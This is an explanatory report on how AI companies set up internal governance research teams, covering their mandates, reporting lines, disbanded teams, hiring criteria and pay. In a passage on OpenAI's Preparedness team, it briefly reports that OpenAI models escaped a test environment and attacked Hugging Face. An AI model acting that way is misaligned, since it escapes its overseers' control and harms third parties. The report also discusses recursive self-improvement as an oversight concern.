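# Governance Research on Advanced AI Inside AI Companies: Skills, Work and Routes to Policy

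## What governance research inside an AI company is

Governance research on advanced AI is the study of the rules, institutions, norms and decision procedures under which people build and use it. Advanced AI means today's most capable general-purpose AI systems and the more capable ones that developers expect to follow. Universities, independent institutes and a few of the companies that build these systems do this research. Researchers inside a company advise its executives on what to train, test and release, and publish work for governments and the public.

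One task gives a good idea of the work. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a research group called the Anthropic Institute, its list of open questions included who around the world "should be made aware" if AI systems begin to improve themselves. Anthropic's executives might want a memo on that question that ends with a recommendation.

They are worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. In its full form, an AI would design and build its successor with no human help, which no system has done yet. So whoever writes the memo needs a way to tell whether the process has started, and finding one is a technical problem.

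Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, provides some of the data. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warn that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Writing code is also the easier part of the job, and full self-improvement would require judgement about which experiment to run next. Favaro and Clark tested this judgement at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, and a Claude model acting as judge preferred the best model's proposed next step to the human's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. An executive who hears only the first result may think full self-improvement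 is closer than it is.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the framing and level of detail of its questions.

Even when the sign is clear, whom to tell is a political question. Warning only Washington could look to Beijing like the start of an American attempt to race ahead, while a public warning would reveal to every rival that the approach works. Anthropic (2026), in the institute's research agenda, asks whether governments or companies should hold the power to slow such a process down. It also proposes studying crisis lines like the Cold War hotline to the Kremlin, but with a company possibly at one end. Whoever receives the warning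 must also be able to act on it. Favaro and Clark argue that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. They add that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. An author who recommends telling a government therefore also needs to explain what that government could do.

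The law may already require the company to report to somebody. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act among the laws that place requirements on the most capable models. Companies have also made promises of their own. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta commits to giving the relevant authorities summaries of the risks from its internal use of AI "as appropriate", with expedited updates if capabilities rise at an unprecedented speed. A lawyer has to work out how much discretion "as appropriate" leaves, and whether competition law or confidentiality clauses would stop the company from warning a rival.

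These answers depend on one another. If a statute requires a report only after an incident, and the measurements climb steadily without one, the company may not have to warn anyone during the months when a warning would be most useful. The governance researcher's part of the memo is to notice that gap and propose a rule to fill it. An early DeepMind job advert, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by a user called vishal, described the aim as identifying "actions, norms, and institutional structures" that could improve decisions about advanced AI. Other questions in the field are broader. The advert for a *Research Fellow* at GovAI, an independent institute, covers threat modelling and the economics and geopolitics of AI, and fellows may produce policy memos, blog posts, academic papers or direct advice.

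### Safety frameworks, capability evaluations and AGI

Meta's promise appears in a safety framework, a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published one.

A framework depends on capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help to make a biological weapon. At Microsoft, for example, staff begin with general benchmarks in areas such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, because a model that does poorly on those is unlikely to be dangerous in the ways the company tracks. A model that does well goes on to a deeper assessment, in which testers attack it, fine-tune it and connect it to tools to find out the most it can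 do. They then rate each tracked capability low, medium, high or critical. A model with a high or critical rating needs further safeguards before release, and Microsoft says it will pause development if it cannot reduce the risk enough.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a much looser idea. GeekWire's *Microsoft forms new superintelligence team to pursue humanist AI under Mustafa Suleyman* defines it as AI that can match or surpass human capabilities across virtually any task, while Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) calls the term "often ambiguous". This ambiguity makes AGI hard to use in a rule, because two companies could disagree in good faith for years about whether either had built it. They could settle within weeks whether a given model had passed a given test, so researchers write rules around narrower capabilities and use "AGI"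 mostly to say what they are preparing for.

### The boundaries with neighbouring work

Technical safety researchers work on the AI systems themselves. *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* gives two examples of work by the company's main technical safety team: amplified oversight (helping people supervise AI on tasks they could not easily check alone) and mechanistic interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model). A technical researcher might ask how to test whether a model is deceiving its operators, while a governance researcher would ask who must run that test, who sees the result, and who can stop a release because of it.

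The two fields overlap in what *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls technical AI governance, "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". Tools for measuring the speed of AI research inside a company are an example. An engineer has to build them, and it makes little sense to do so without knowing which decision the measurements will inform. Replying to vishal's advert, a leader of DeepMind's technical safety work called the two kinds of question "coupled" and wanted the mechanisms designed together.

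Compliance staff apply existing rules. For example, Microsoft AI's *Technical Program Manager, Responsible AI* makes sure that teams working on the Copilot assistant follow principles the company has already adopted. Governance researchers ask whether those principles are the right ones. This distinction is clearer for statutes than for safety frameworks, because the company writes the frameworks it has to follow. The person best able to explain what a threshold means is often the one who argued for it, so researchers may end up interpreting their own drafts.

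The boundary with the public policy team is harder to see from outside, because researchers and policy staff may write about the same bill, use the same internal data and meet the same officials. A public policy team presents the company's positions to governments, including by lobbying. When Anthropic launched the institute, it also announced an expansion of its Public Policy team, which it said covers areas where the company "has defined priorities and perspectives", including export controls and infrastructure investment. Researchers, unlike advocates, are supposed to start with a question rather than a position, and to be free to reach conclusions that are inconvenient for the company.

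At OpenAI the two overlap by design. Dean Ball, who leads its Strategic Futures team, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World* that the team would work on both proposals for legislation and governance within the company. OpenAI compares the team to "an internal think tank" in its advert for *Program Manager, Strategic Futures*, but lists the job under Global Affairs, a department whose policy staff Ball counts among the team's collaborators. A reader cannot tell from the team's name whether its work is research or advocacy, though none of this proves that it is advocacy.

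### Which companies have a team

Three companies have a group whose main business is recognisably governance research.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Strategy and Governance team, led by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, conducts research and briefs senior leaders on AGI governance. It also runs strategic projects with the company's policy, safety and responsibility staff, according to the advert for its *Researcher, Frontier Strategy & Governance* role. OpenAI's Strategic Futures team is newer and smaller. Its one overarching question, according to *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), is how to restructure a free society so that people keep their rights and agency once AI becomes transformative. The Anthropic Institute, led by the company's co-founder Jack Clark, combines three existing teams that test the limits of AI systems, study how people use them and track their economic effects.

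The three do different kinds of work. Much of the Anthropic Institute's work is measurement, and some of its staff are machine learning engineers who would count as technical researchers anywhere else. DeepMind's advert puts far more emphasis on writing memos for decision-makers inside the company.

Microsoft comes close to having a fourth, the Futures team in its AI division. According to the advert for a *Member of Futures Team (Frontier Risk & Alignment)*, the person hired would write papers, internal memos and briefings on subjects that include preparing for superintelligence, and would advise on Microsoft's safety framework and on whether models are ready for release. They would also help define how models should behave, which is closer to moral philosophy and alignment research.

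The public job adverts and safety documents of Meta, Amazon and xAI show no governance research team. The nearest group at Meta is Preparedness, and the advert for Meta's *Research Engineer, Preparedness* (2026) describes a highly technical job building capability evaluations. The closest match at Amazon is Amazon's *Principal Product Manager-Technical, Responsible AI Product Policy*, a mostly compliance job that involves writing, implementing and enforcing product policies. xAI has advertised a job with "governance" in the title, but xAI's *Security Engineer* (2026) is a security compliance role. xAI may also no longer belong on the list, since WIRED reported on a letter that described it as unclear whether the company, now part of SpaceX, was still competing to build the most advanced models.

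People at these three companies may well do governance research under some other title. All three have published safety frameworks, including Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), and someone had to work out what to put in them. But a company can evidently produce a framework without a standing research team, so a published framework is poor evidence that such a team exists.

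### Why do this work inside a company

Companies cite access to information as the reason to do this research in-house. Anthropic says its institute can draw on facts "that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess", and the imaginary memo partly supports this. Nobody outside could have counted Claude's share of the company's code or searched real research sessions for the point where a human took a wrong turn. A company can also give outsiders access, as when METR used internal data to assess how far AI had accelerated research at Anthropic by October 2026. But the company decides which outsiders get that access, while employees have it every day.

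The other reason is to influence decisions. Ball expects AI companies to shape, and perhaps make, some of the most important decisions about how advanced AI is governed. He concluded that he had to "go inside" to get any further with his own ideas, but added that this followed from his particular career and that people can do good policy work elsewhere. Anthropic says the institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes", and DeepMind wants its researchers to look for projects that will affect what executives decide. These are statements of intent from people who are recruiting or have just been recruited.

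The employer's interest works against both. AI companies make money from the systems that their governance researchers study, and a good recommendation might delay a product or bring in a regulator. Such teams attract suspicion early. When Ball took the OpenAI job, Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) presented the hire as a gain for a company already skilled at dealing with Washington, which now had someone "who knows government on their side".

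Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* graded nine AI companies. The institute's summary reports that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI gave reassuring public messages that diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation. The institute is not neutral, since one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Its finding concerns the companies' leaders, not their researchers, but the researchers advise those leaders.

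Motives are hard to separate even in a single publication. Clark helped to found Anthropic and leads its institute that studies recursive self-improvement. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the trend would, if anything, speed up, and he puts the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Such a forecast is a warning to governments and also, to some extent, an advertisement to investors. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's account of its own progress.

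## Giving the team a mandate and a place in the company

The founder of a governance research team decides how directly researchers feel the company's financial interest in their findings, though the founder cannot remove that interest. The founder does this by choosing who reads the researchers' work, who manages them, how close they sit to engineers and lobbyists, and how large the team is. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have made these choices differently, and OpenAI has had to make them several times.

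### Whom the team serves

A team that writes only for executives can use confidential data and be blunt. But nobody outside will learn what it advised, so the executives can ignore it with few consequences. Publishing lets other researchers check the work and puts some pressure on the company, but the company will then want to approve the text, and no executive has to read it. All three companies say they want both. In a small team, the same people write for both audiences, and the chief executive's requests tend to have shorter deadlines.

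DeepMind's team seems to have moved closer to the company's executives. It began as Long-term Strategy and Governance, and its head, Allan Dafoe, was a senior staff research scientist, according to his profile page at IGCC, a University of California institute. The early notice that vishal posted described work "from a long-term global perspective" and did not mention briefing executives. By March 2026 DeepMind had renamed the team Frontier Strategy and Governance. Its advert from that month lists six responsibilities, four of which concern readers inside the company. The early notice listed no duties, so part of the difference may come from the format. The statement of purpose hardly changed, except that preparing for "a future with advanced AI" became preparing for "a world with advanced AI".

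A second, separate team at Google DeepMind now works on long-run questions too. *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research* advertises a job on that team, which looks for a path to good futures with AGI. Dafoe's title has also grown. Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* gives it as Director of Frontier Safety and Governance, so he may be responsible for more than the team that was hiring.

When Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute in March 2026, it put informing the public ahead of advising the company. The institute's stated goal was to "tell the world what we're learning" while building advanced AI, and to work with outsiders on the risks. It began with three teams, the Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and Economic Research, and was also starting work on forecasting AI progress and on how AI will interact with the legal system. Later in the announcement, Anthropic says that what the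 institute hears from workers, industries and communities is supposed to inform how Anthropic "as a whole chooses to act", which leaves open who would act.

In July 2026, OpenAI gave Strategic Futures an explicit mandate covering both public policy and the company's own rules. Ball listed the team's subjects in Hyperdimensional as catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement, the labour market, and relations between AI companies, governments and society. The team has run a blog since August, where Ball states that posts give their authors' views and not the company's. The blog makes the public policy work easy for outsiders to follow, but they have no similar view of the work on the company's rules.

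### Whom the team reports to

Ball reports to Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. On paper, a strategy officer has less reason than a head of product or of lobbying to want a particular answer. Kwon also welcomed disagreement in advance, telling Axios that the company would be better for having Ball "pressure-test and shape our thinking". But after an economist resigned in 2025, Kwon wrote in a memo that OpenAI should build solutions as well as identify problems, according to Particle News's summary of WIRED's reporting. That is reasonable to ask of people who advise a company, but it could discourage a researcher who has found a serious problem but has no solution.

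At Anthropic, Clark took the new title of Head of Public Benefit to lead the institute. As a co-founder, he can get a hearing from the other founders directly and protect staff whose findings annoy a product team. But he is also one of the people whose decisions the institute ought to examine, so an economist who concludes that Anthropic's strategy is harmful has to report this to someone who helped set it.

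A team can also advise the board. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI until October 2024, describes in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* advising both the company's executives and its board on its readiness for AGI. A board can overrule a chief executive, so a team can bring it warnings that the executives dislike. But boards meet rarely, and companies make most decisions about a model between meetings. A team would probably do best if it had a standing right to address the board and reported to a manager with no product to ship.

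### Engineers and lobbyists

Governance researchers who rarely talk to engineers risk proposing rules that nobody can implement. Ball called collaboration with technical staff particularly important for understanding new risks and seeing how AI is developing more broadly. Anthropic went further and put machine learning engineers inside the institute. It also hired Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, to connect its economics research to the training of models. Employing its own engineers costs a team more and may pull it towards questions it can measure, but borrowing them means fitting in with other managers' priorities.

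Placing the team near the company's lobbyists also has advantages. Policy staff know which bills are moving and which officials are undecided, and a paper is of little use after the vote. Working closely together also makes it easier to avoid publishing one view while lobbying for another, which would make the company look foolish.

It is unclear how close Strategic Futures is to Global Affairs, the department under which its job advert appears. Global Affairs builds relationships with governments and regulators and communicates the company's priorities, according to OpenAI's *Global Campaigns and Special Projects Manager, Global Affairs*. But Ball reports to Kwon, and the programme manager OpenAI wants to hire for the team would coordinate with Global Affairs, Legal, Research and other groups, which suggests that Global Affairs is a separate department. The advert's placement may only reflect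 a choice of category on the careers page.

OpenAI's economic research team belonged to Brundage's group until 2024 and later reported to Chris Lehane, the head of Global Affairs, according to Particle News. One of its economists, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm". beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces part of the original WIRED story, in which four anonymous sources said that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative effects. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. Anonymous sources and one farewell message are not enough to establish what happened, or that the reporting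 line caused it. But they give a researcher considering a job under a lobbying chief good reason to ask who decides what gets published.

Anthropic separated research from policy work more clearly. Its Public Policy team has its own head, Sarah Heck, who previously ran external affairs, and the company announced a Washington office for policy work at the same time as the institute. When the teams are separate, someone has to pass the research findings to the policy staff, who are free to ignore the awkward ones.

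### How large it is

The institute started with around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. A group of that size can produce its own data and survive a few resignations. But nearly all of them came from existing teams, so the launch added less capacity than 30 new hires would have. Merging the teams did not automatically give them a common purpose, and Anthropic was also hiring a small analytical staff to connect the parts of the research agenda.

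OpenAI calls Strategic Futures "intentionally lean". The leader of such a team can read every draft, and its members can agree on a position without many meetings. Dealing with the rest of the company is harder for a small team. OpenAI's programme manager would keep the team's roadmaps and decision logs, prepare briefings for executives, steer publications through internal approval and coordinate with at least seven other groups. That is a lot of administration for a team of a few writers, who would have to do it themselves if nobody were hired for it.

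### How OpenAI's earlier teams ended

OpenAI employed governance researchers long before it hired Ball. Brundage joined its policy team as a research scientist and became head of Policy Research. By his account, the teams he led started the company's programme in which outsiders attack its models before release, and drove the work on its first several system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. In an advert for a Policy Research post, OpenAI offered work "of immediate relevance to OpenAI decision-making" and a remit to publish.

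AGI Readiness replaced Policy Research, and Brundage's job became narrower. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that his job had once covered methods of safety testing and current questions of national and international governance, but by the end covered only the handling of a possible superhuman AGI. Over the same years, OpenAI hired senior people with political experience, including Lehane and Anna Makanju, a former national security official in the Obama administration. They took over some of the research on near-term policy. Silicon Valley calls this "getting layered", and it happens to early employees at many fast-growing companies. It need not mean that anyone at OpenAI disliked the research.

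Brundage announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving, mainly to publish more freely and be more independent. The AGI Readiness team ended with his departure. Its economists moved to work under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, and the other staff joined various existing teams. Brundage and his colleague Joshua Achiam worked to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team Achiam was building. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, resigned soon afterwards. Futurism quotes her as believing that she could pursue safe and beneficial AGI "more effectively externally". She also told colleagues that she saw no place to continue this kind of work inside OpenAI.

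Mission Alignment lasted less than a year and a half. OpenAI broke it up in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became "chief futurist", but by mid-August he was leaving too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the chief futurist among several departures, along with the heads of ethics and safety.

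At each step most of the staff kept their jobs, and OpenAI could fairly say that much of the work continued. But Brundage had also been telling the executives and the board where the company fell short on readiness for AGI. In his farewell post, he said where the economists and some of the projects would move, but he named nobody who would take over advising the company's leaders.

### The dispute over Preparedness

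Preparedness was the OpenAI team that worked out whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. Its work was technical, but governance researchers relied on it, and Ball had named the team as a partner when he announced Strategic Futures. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, Ball's first month in the job. OpenAI's models had recently escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

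*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the newspaper's account. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appears to have lost their job. The head of Preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, had held the post only since February. He moved to work on the safety of recursive self-improvement, according to Fame Systems, an IT firm that also summarised the report on its website.

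OpenAI denied the story on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which had published Constantin's article without asking the company for comment. The spokesperson said research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

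In both accounts, separate leaders handle separate risks, but the accounts differ on whether the result is still a team. Constantin objects that no single team now has a full view of the risks. In its reply, OpenAI at least identifies one person who could have that view, Jain, although Jain's predecessor had only just left.

Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defending the restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Integration can help, because a biosecurity specialist who works beside the people building a model can object while the design is still easy to change. But the same specialist also spends every day with colleagues who want to release the model, and a danger that combines two subjects may end up with nobody responsible for it. A governance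 researcher drafting a release rule needs somebody to say how dangerous the model is overall. If Jain's office can do that, the disagreement over the restructuring is mostly about what to call it.

### Signs that a mandate is failing

The easiest weakness to spot from outside is that no specific person has to respond to the team's advice. DeepMind's researchers brief "senior leadership", and the Anthropic Institute informs the company "as a whole", but neither phrase identifies who must reply. Dafoe and Clark may be senior enough to get an answer anyway, but their successors might not be. A founder can address this at the start by naming the executive who must respond to each recommendation and setting a deadline. That alone will not keep a team open, since AGI Readiness advised the executives and the board and still closed.

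A team's funding is harder to see. OpenAI's Superalignment team, a technical group working on the control of future AI, reportedly never received the computing power the company had promised. Governance researchers need less hardware, but they need salaries and engineers' time. The Decoder reports that Anthropic was suing 17 federal agencies over its designation as a supply-chain risk when it launched its institute, and that Clark said he had "no concerns" about research funding. A budget fixed for several years would give his staff more security than his assurance does, because it would remain in place if he left or the company's revenue fell.

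The best-documented weakness is dependence on one leader. Fortune (2024) relayed a report that OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment and folded it into wider research, just as its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. AGI Readiness ended five months later, when Brundage left. The departures may not fully explain why the teams ended, because leaders also leave when their teams are already in decline. Newly hired executives had taken over some of Brundage's subjects well before he resigned, and Meyer suggests that losing the economists as well may have finally prompted him to leave, though Brundage did not give that as a reason.

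Staff who want an early warning should therefore watch which subjects the team loses, rather than wait for a resignation. Strategic Futures is too new to show much either way. Ball still headed it when he published *The Silent Consensus* (2026) in November, four months after he started. His subjects overlap with those of the lawyers, lobbyists and safety staff, so many colleagues could take them over.

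## Choosing the mix of expertise and hiring for it

Governance research on advanced AI has no standard qualification, so each company has had to decide which older disciplines to recruit from. Seven job adverts show what three of them asked for. The oldest is one vishal posted for DeepMind's Long-term Strategy and Governance team. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the Effective Altruism Forum, dates it to 13 September 2021. Google DeepMind advertised for the same team, by then renamed, in March 2026.

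OpenAI's advert for a *Policy Research Scientist, Geopolitics* is undated and comes from the Policy Research team that the company later replaced. In 2026 OpenAI also advertised for a programme manager for Strategic Futures. The remaining three adverts are from Anthropic, also in 2026, and sought an analyst for its institute, a *Research Economist, Economic Research* and a *Member of Staff, AI & Rule of Law*.

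| Advert | Disciplines | Degree | Experience | Technical knowledge | Expected output | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vishal, for DeepMind, 2021 | Political science, international relations, technology policy, economics, history, institution design, ethics, philosophy, technical AI | PhD or equivalent experience | No minimum | Preferred | None listed | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, March 2026 | Forecasting, geopolitics, international relations and security, global governance, political economy, technical governance, risk management, history of technology | PhD, master's-level research or practical experience | 5+ years | Knowledge of the technical landscape; machine learning expertise an advantage | Briefings, memos, risk analysis, research projects | Not stated |
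| OpenAI, geopolitics, undated | Computer science, engineering, law, philosophy, economics, political science | PhD or equivalent, or a research record | No minimum | Familiarity with recent AI | Published research, policy solutions, advice to decision-makers | Not stated |
| OpenAI, programme manager, 2026 | Public policy, law, economics, political science, history, institutional design, technology | None named | 5+ years | Proficiency with AI tools | Plans, briefings, decision documents | $250,000–$280,000 plus equity |
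| Anthropic, analyst, 2026 | AI, labour economics, national security, technology governance | Bachelor's or equivalent | 7+ years | Able to read technical work | Memos, public reports, demonstrations | $295,000–$345,000 |
| Anthropic, economist, 2026 | Economics | PhD | No minimum | Python, R, SQL or similar | Economic reports, papers, policy briefs | $300,000–$405,000 |
| Anthropic, rule of law, 2026 | Law, political science, government, public policy | PhD level, or senior government experience | 5 years preferred | Deep expertise in AI | Evaluations, legal and institutional analysis | $295,000–$345,000 |

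The OpenAI programme manager would organise research rather than do it, so only the list of disciplines, which describes the whole team, can be compared with the other rows. In his Hyperdimensional announcement, Ball said he hoped the researchers would form "a heterodox team" drawn from many disciplines, and he invited interested readers to get in touch.

### What changed at DeepMind

In 2021 DeepMind listed ethics and philosophy among the team's fields. In March 2026 it left out both and added forecasting, security, risk management and technical governance. It also asked for at least five years' experience, where it had previously set no minimum. The first duty it listed in 2026 was to prepare briefings and recommendations for the company's leaders.

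In September 2024, a Google DeepMind job advert still listed ethics and philosophy, but had added national security, hardware, supply chains and machine learning. The company dropped philosophy from the list at some point in the following eighteen months. The 2024 advert was mainly aimed at people in early and mid-career, whereas by 2026 the company preferred mid-career and senior people.

DeepMind's other adverts suggest that it has not lost interest in ethics. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Humanity, Ethics and Alignment* advertises a job on a separate team devoted to the subject. In August 2026 the company also wanted someone to lead governance research on its safety framework, and the advert for that job, *Research Scientist, FSF Risk Modeling and Governance, DeepMind*, lists philosophy among the acceptable doctorates, along with economics and the sciences. The 2024 team had helped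 to build that framework, so some of its philosophical work may have moved when the framework did. The separate ethics team cannot fully explain why the governance team stopped listing ethics, because DeepMind already had an ethics team in 2021, when the governance team still listed the subject.

Three adverts from one team over five years can show what its managers chose to emphasise, but not whom they hired. The 2026 list also ends with "other domains", which could include philosophy. An appointment can differ widely from an advert, as Anthropic's rule of law team shows. The company asks applicants for a primary degree in law, political science or a related field, or leadership experience in government. It chose Matt Botvinick to lead the work. He was formerly a professor of neural computation and a research director at DeepMind, and had since become a resident fellow at Yale Law School.

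### Pay

A governance researcher at one of these companies earns several times what a university pays a junior academic. Brown University (2026) offered $85,000 a year for a two-year economics research post with no teaching. Anthropic's *Research Economist, Economic Research* (2026), posted in February, listed a salary of $275,000 to $370,000. Within months the company had raised both ends of that range by about 9%, which put the bottom at about three and a half times Brown's salary.

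Engineers in the same institute can earn far more. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Takeoff Intel* offers $350,000 to $850,000 for work on the team that measures how much of Anthropic's AI research is now done by AI. The top of that range is about two and a half times the top of the analyst's. At Google DeepMind, the safety framework post pays more than a technical job, probably because it involves managing a team. It pays $207,000 to $300,000 in the United States, plus a bonus and equity, while *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026) offers $174,000 to $253,000.

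At OpenAI, the programme manager's pay range starts well above that of policy staff, which starts at $171,000 (*Public Policy Manager, Global Affairs*, 2026). Both ranges end at $280,000.

High salaries let companies hire experienced people from universities and government, but this takes them away from the institutions best placed to check the companies' claims. The salaries also make it expensive for a researcher to resign over a disagreement. With equity, a researcher loses money if a recommendation lowers the company's value. A founder who worries about that could offer more salary and less equity, or hire academics on leave who have a job to return to. Anton Korinek, for example, joined Anthropic's economists while on leave from a professorship at the University of Virginia.

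### What each discipline contributes

Political scientists in international relations study how states read one another's intentions, and why one state's precaution can look like a threat to another. One question OpenAI set for its geopolitics researcher was how different "geopolitical actors" might anticipate and react to the company's developments. Dafoe came to AI from international relations. He was a professor at Yale working on peace between great powers, according to the Oxford Martin School, and examined reputation and honour as motives for war.

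The same OpenAI advert includes the question of what lessons from non-proliferation regimes might apply to AGI, which needs a historian. People may favour nuclear treaties as a model for AI because they are familiar, and a historian can say which features made the treaties work and so where the comparison fails. One such feature is that inspectors can account for physical material, which is harder to do for an AI model because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place.

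Economists are useful for working out what caused what. People Anthropic interviewed at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. An economist would look for similar companies that had not adopted AI to estimate how much of that reduction would have happened anyway. Economists also bring ideas about policy instruments. Anthropic asks in its research agenda whether AI companies, working with government, could have "dials" for slowing the spread of AI in a particular sector, much as a central bank uses interest rates to restrain inflation. Anthropic's *Transformative AI Research Economist, Economic Research* describes a more speculative job, which includes publishing forecasts of growth and unemployment for several possible rates of AI progress.

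Lawyers know what existing rules cover. Anthropic's agenda suggests that naval law on abandoned ships might guide how to treat AI agents that run without human oversight. A drifting ship is still a danger to others, and somebody may own it. The same could be true of an agent that keeps buying and selling after its user has forgotten about it. A lawyer can work out which duties carry over and stop colleagues from writing new rules that aren't needed.

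That law works only if an investigator can tell whose agent it was, so Anthropic also asks whether an agent can have a unique identity that it reliably gives even when no human is in control. This is a question for machine learning researchers, who can build such an identifier and measure how often it fails. OpenAI has had a team for turning what its *Researcher, Trustworthy AI* calls "nebulous policy problems" into ones that technical methods can handle.

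Security specialists think about what an opponent would do. Anthropic's agenda includes the question of whether AI will structurally favour the attacker in areas such as hacking and biology, and the answer affects how long a company should give defenders to prepare before releasing a model. Some of this work has been very practical, such as testing whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Research Scientist, Geopolitics* credits the company's geopolitics researchers with the first such tests by any AI company.

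Forecasters turn vague worries into numbers that others can check later. One of the agenda's questions is how measurements of AI research could give early warning of recursive self-improvement. A good forecaster would choose the measurements in advance, assign probabilities to the possible results and write down what would count as being wrong. Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Takeoff Intel* (2026) asks for people with this habit: "state confidence, name what would change your conclusion".

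Deciding who should act on a forecast is a matter of institutional design, the study of how to divide authority so that an organisation decides well. Anthropic asks how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid AI self-improvement, to test the decisions of company leaders, boards and governments. A specialist in institutional design would want the exercise to include awkward cases, such as a chief executive who disagrees with the board or a regulator who cannot be reached.

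Philosophers are most useful on questions that mix facts and values. The agenda includes the questions of where humans have an advantage over machines in overseeing AI, and where there is a "legal or normative requirement" for a human to take part. The answer to the first will change each year as the systems improve, but the answer to the second may not, since people might reasonably insist on a human judge even if a machine made fewer mistakes. A team that confuses the two could recommend removing human oversight as soon as a benchmark score is high enough.

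### Generalists and specialists

DeepMind has wanted generalists since its first job notice, though it also expects them to have expertise in a particular field. Anthropic asks its analyst for work that draws on several disciplines and is "not siloed in one field", but it wants its economists to be specialists.

A generalist suits a team that serves executives, because the questions executives ask may change subject from month to month. In a small team, hiring a specialist also means leaving some other subject uncovered. But specialists catch errors that a well-read generalist would miss. A generalist can summarise a study of AI and employment accurately without noticing that its comparison group makes the result worthless, and the error will then reach the chief executive in a memo. Outside experts are also more likely to take a finding seriously if it comes from someone they recognise as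 a fellow specialist.

A team's planned output is a fair guide to the mix of expertise it needs. Generalists can make up most of a team that will mainly interpret other people's evidence, provided the team knows whom to ask. If the team will publish its own data, it needs specialists before it starts, because they will decide what data to collect.

### Doctorates and government experience

Anthropic treats the two as alternatives for its rule of law post. A doctorate shows that someone has spent years on a question with no known answer and has defended the result to hostile readers. Many of this field's questions also have no known answer. But academic work is slow, and an academic may still be refining a paper after the decision it was meant to inform has been made.

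Former officials know which department has the legal power to act, how long a rule takes to write and what a minister will read, so they can spot an impractical recommendation in minutes. They may also dismiss ideas too readily, because a proposal that had no chance when they were in office may have become possible since. If a company hires from government, critics will probably ask whether it is using those hires to influence their former colleagues.

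Most companies will consider both people with doctorates and people with practical experience. In 2021, DeepMind accepted practical experience in place of a doctorate. Its December 2025 advert for the Post-AGI team listed a PhD without an alternative, but six months later *Research Scientist, Social Sciences, Post-AGI Research, DeepMind* (2026) accepted "equivalent practical experience". A team of any size has little reason to hire only one of these groups, since each is good at what the other is weak at.

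### How much machine learning to require

The companies disagree most about how much machine learning expertise to require. Ball wrote that "machine-learning or AI policy expertise is not a requirement" for Strategic Futures. DeepMind's governance team expects knowledge of the technical landscape and counts machine learning expertise as an advantage. Anthropic's analysts need not be machine learning researchers, but they must be able to read technical work and question the people who produced it. DeepMind's Post-AGI team requires two years of experience with machine learning or AI research, even from a sociologist or a lawyer.

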